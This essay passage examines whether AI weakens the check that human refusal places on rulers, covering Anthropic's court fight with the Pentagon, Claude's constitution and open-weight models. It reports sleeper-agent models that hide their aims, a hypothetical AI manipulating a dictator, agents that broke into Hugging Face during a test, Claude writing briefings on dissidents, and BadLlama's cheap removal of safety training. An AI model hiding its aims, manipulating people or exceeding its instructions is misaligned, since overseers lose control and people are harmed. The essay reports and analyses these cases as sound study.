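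### Whether the model obeys

The comparison so far assumes that the model follows orders. Forethought thinks leaders could make advanced AI loyal to one person, but does not expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make systems follow the law as well. In one of its scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority. The robots then follow some illegal orders, which could make them useful in a coup even if they are not wholly loyal.

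Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people through threats and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. An AI agent can't go to prison, and it can only simulate devotion to the Party. He writes that "machine loyalty" will not be loyalty at all in human terms.

This is true, but a ruler needs obedience more than devotion. Veitch is more convincing about what happens when something goes wrong. A ruler who suspects a colonel can frighten him, promote him or have him followed, but if he suspects a model, he has to trust engineers to test and retrain it. Forethought points out that researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

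Harari warns that a dictator could become the puppet of his own AI system. He told Spotmedia that an AI that manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid person. Like Forethought's scenario of a loyal AI workforce, this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and nobody yet knows whether such systems would be loyal to a ruler or manipulate him.

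A more ordinary problem is that current AI systems sometimes go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A ruler faces a different danger from an AI agent that takes a task too far than from a clerk who refuses one. An agent ordered to find disloyal officials might break into the army's network to look for them, and the generals might think a purge had begun. Human officers also misunderstand orders, but copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which 90,000 officers rarely do.

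### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The company that builds a model can also refuse. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the defence department's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

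Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon's spokesperson, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If an agency legally bought location records on millions of people and had a model write a file on each, the agency could call the work lawful and Anthropic could still call it mass surveillance.

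On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He added that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

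Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

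The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a system. The Washington judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

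The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

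The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

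### How much a developer's refusal restrains a government

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the armed forces cannot be sure an essential system will work if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry about a weapon or a battlefield map. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of an AI company. But a government planning to spy on its opponents would want the same assurance that the system will work, and would also call the spying lawful.

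Anthropic had less power over the department than the argument suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude. It would probably have learned of a breach only if an official had told somebody, so its refusal depended on human staff willing to leak.

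A general who refuses an order can lose his command the same day, but replacing Anthropic took longer. The government wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the ban, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending its use. Such a delay is still only a weak restraint on a government that has other suppliers.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. According to OpenAI's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that rules out intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" leaves out the problem Anthropic had raised, that a model might collect more than its user meant it to. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud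 with its own safety software and keep cleared employees involved, which could let OpenAI notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed.

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the company wants the model to behave. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those others with AI might remove a check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

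The instruction has limits in practice. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A model also has to recognise what it is doing, which can be harder than it is for a soldier who sees the crowd in front of him. A model that summarises 25 posts at a time may be unable to tell whether its user is a market researcher or a secret policeman. Claude wrote daily briefings on dissidents for a Chinese security bureau before Anthropic banned the account.

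A government can also choose models that refuse less. The Washington ruling makes this easier by letting the department count restrictions built into a model as a reason to exclude it. Governments have always been able to promote obedient officials, but filling an army with them takes years, whereas switching to a more obedient model could take months.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Once a government has copied an open-weight model's files, the developer can't cut off its access, change the terms or see what the model is doing. Mali's intelligence service uses a locally installed model, and the Chinese special operations teams in OpenAI's reports mostly ran open-weight ones.

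Built-in refusals offer little protection here, because anyone who has a model's files can train it further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. A security service could easily afford that, and one competent engineer could do the work.

Developers may keep control of their most capable models, and a government that needed one would still have to bargain for it. But sorting messages, translating letters and writing files on petitioners don't require the best model, so for this work a developer's refusal is mostly an inconvenience. The power to refuse passes from a company abroad to a few engineers at home, whom the police can intimidate.

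### Who makes the arrests

Police officers and soldiers still do this work, and the cases above suggest that their refusals have restrained rulers more than refusals by other staff. The coup in Moscow failed because armed men refused to attack, and replacing every Soviet censor and telephone listener with software would not have changed that.

AI can still make refusal less likely by changing what the ruler has to ask officers to do. Arresting 200 organisers at home, with five officers for each, takes 1,000 officers, one eighth of the force that stood by in Leipzig. Each team meets one frightened person instead of a crowd, and never sees the other 199 arrests. In Harari's example from Iran, officers have even less to do, because none has to confront a woman in the street. Cameras with face recognition identify women who drive without a headscarf, and the authorities punish them, for example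 by confiscating the car.

This works only if the software picks the right people and the others stay at home. In September 1989 police arrested dozens of people outside the Leipzig church where the marches began. The officers obeyed, but the marches kept growing until there were too many people to arrest, and the authorities had to choose between shooting and giving way.
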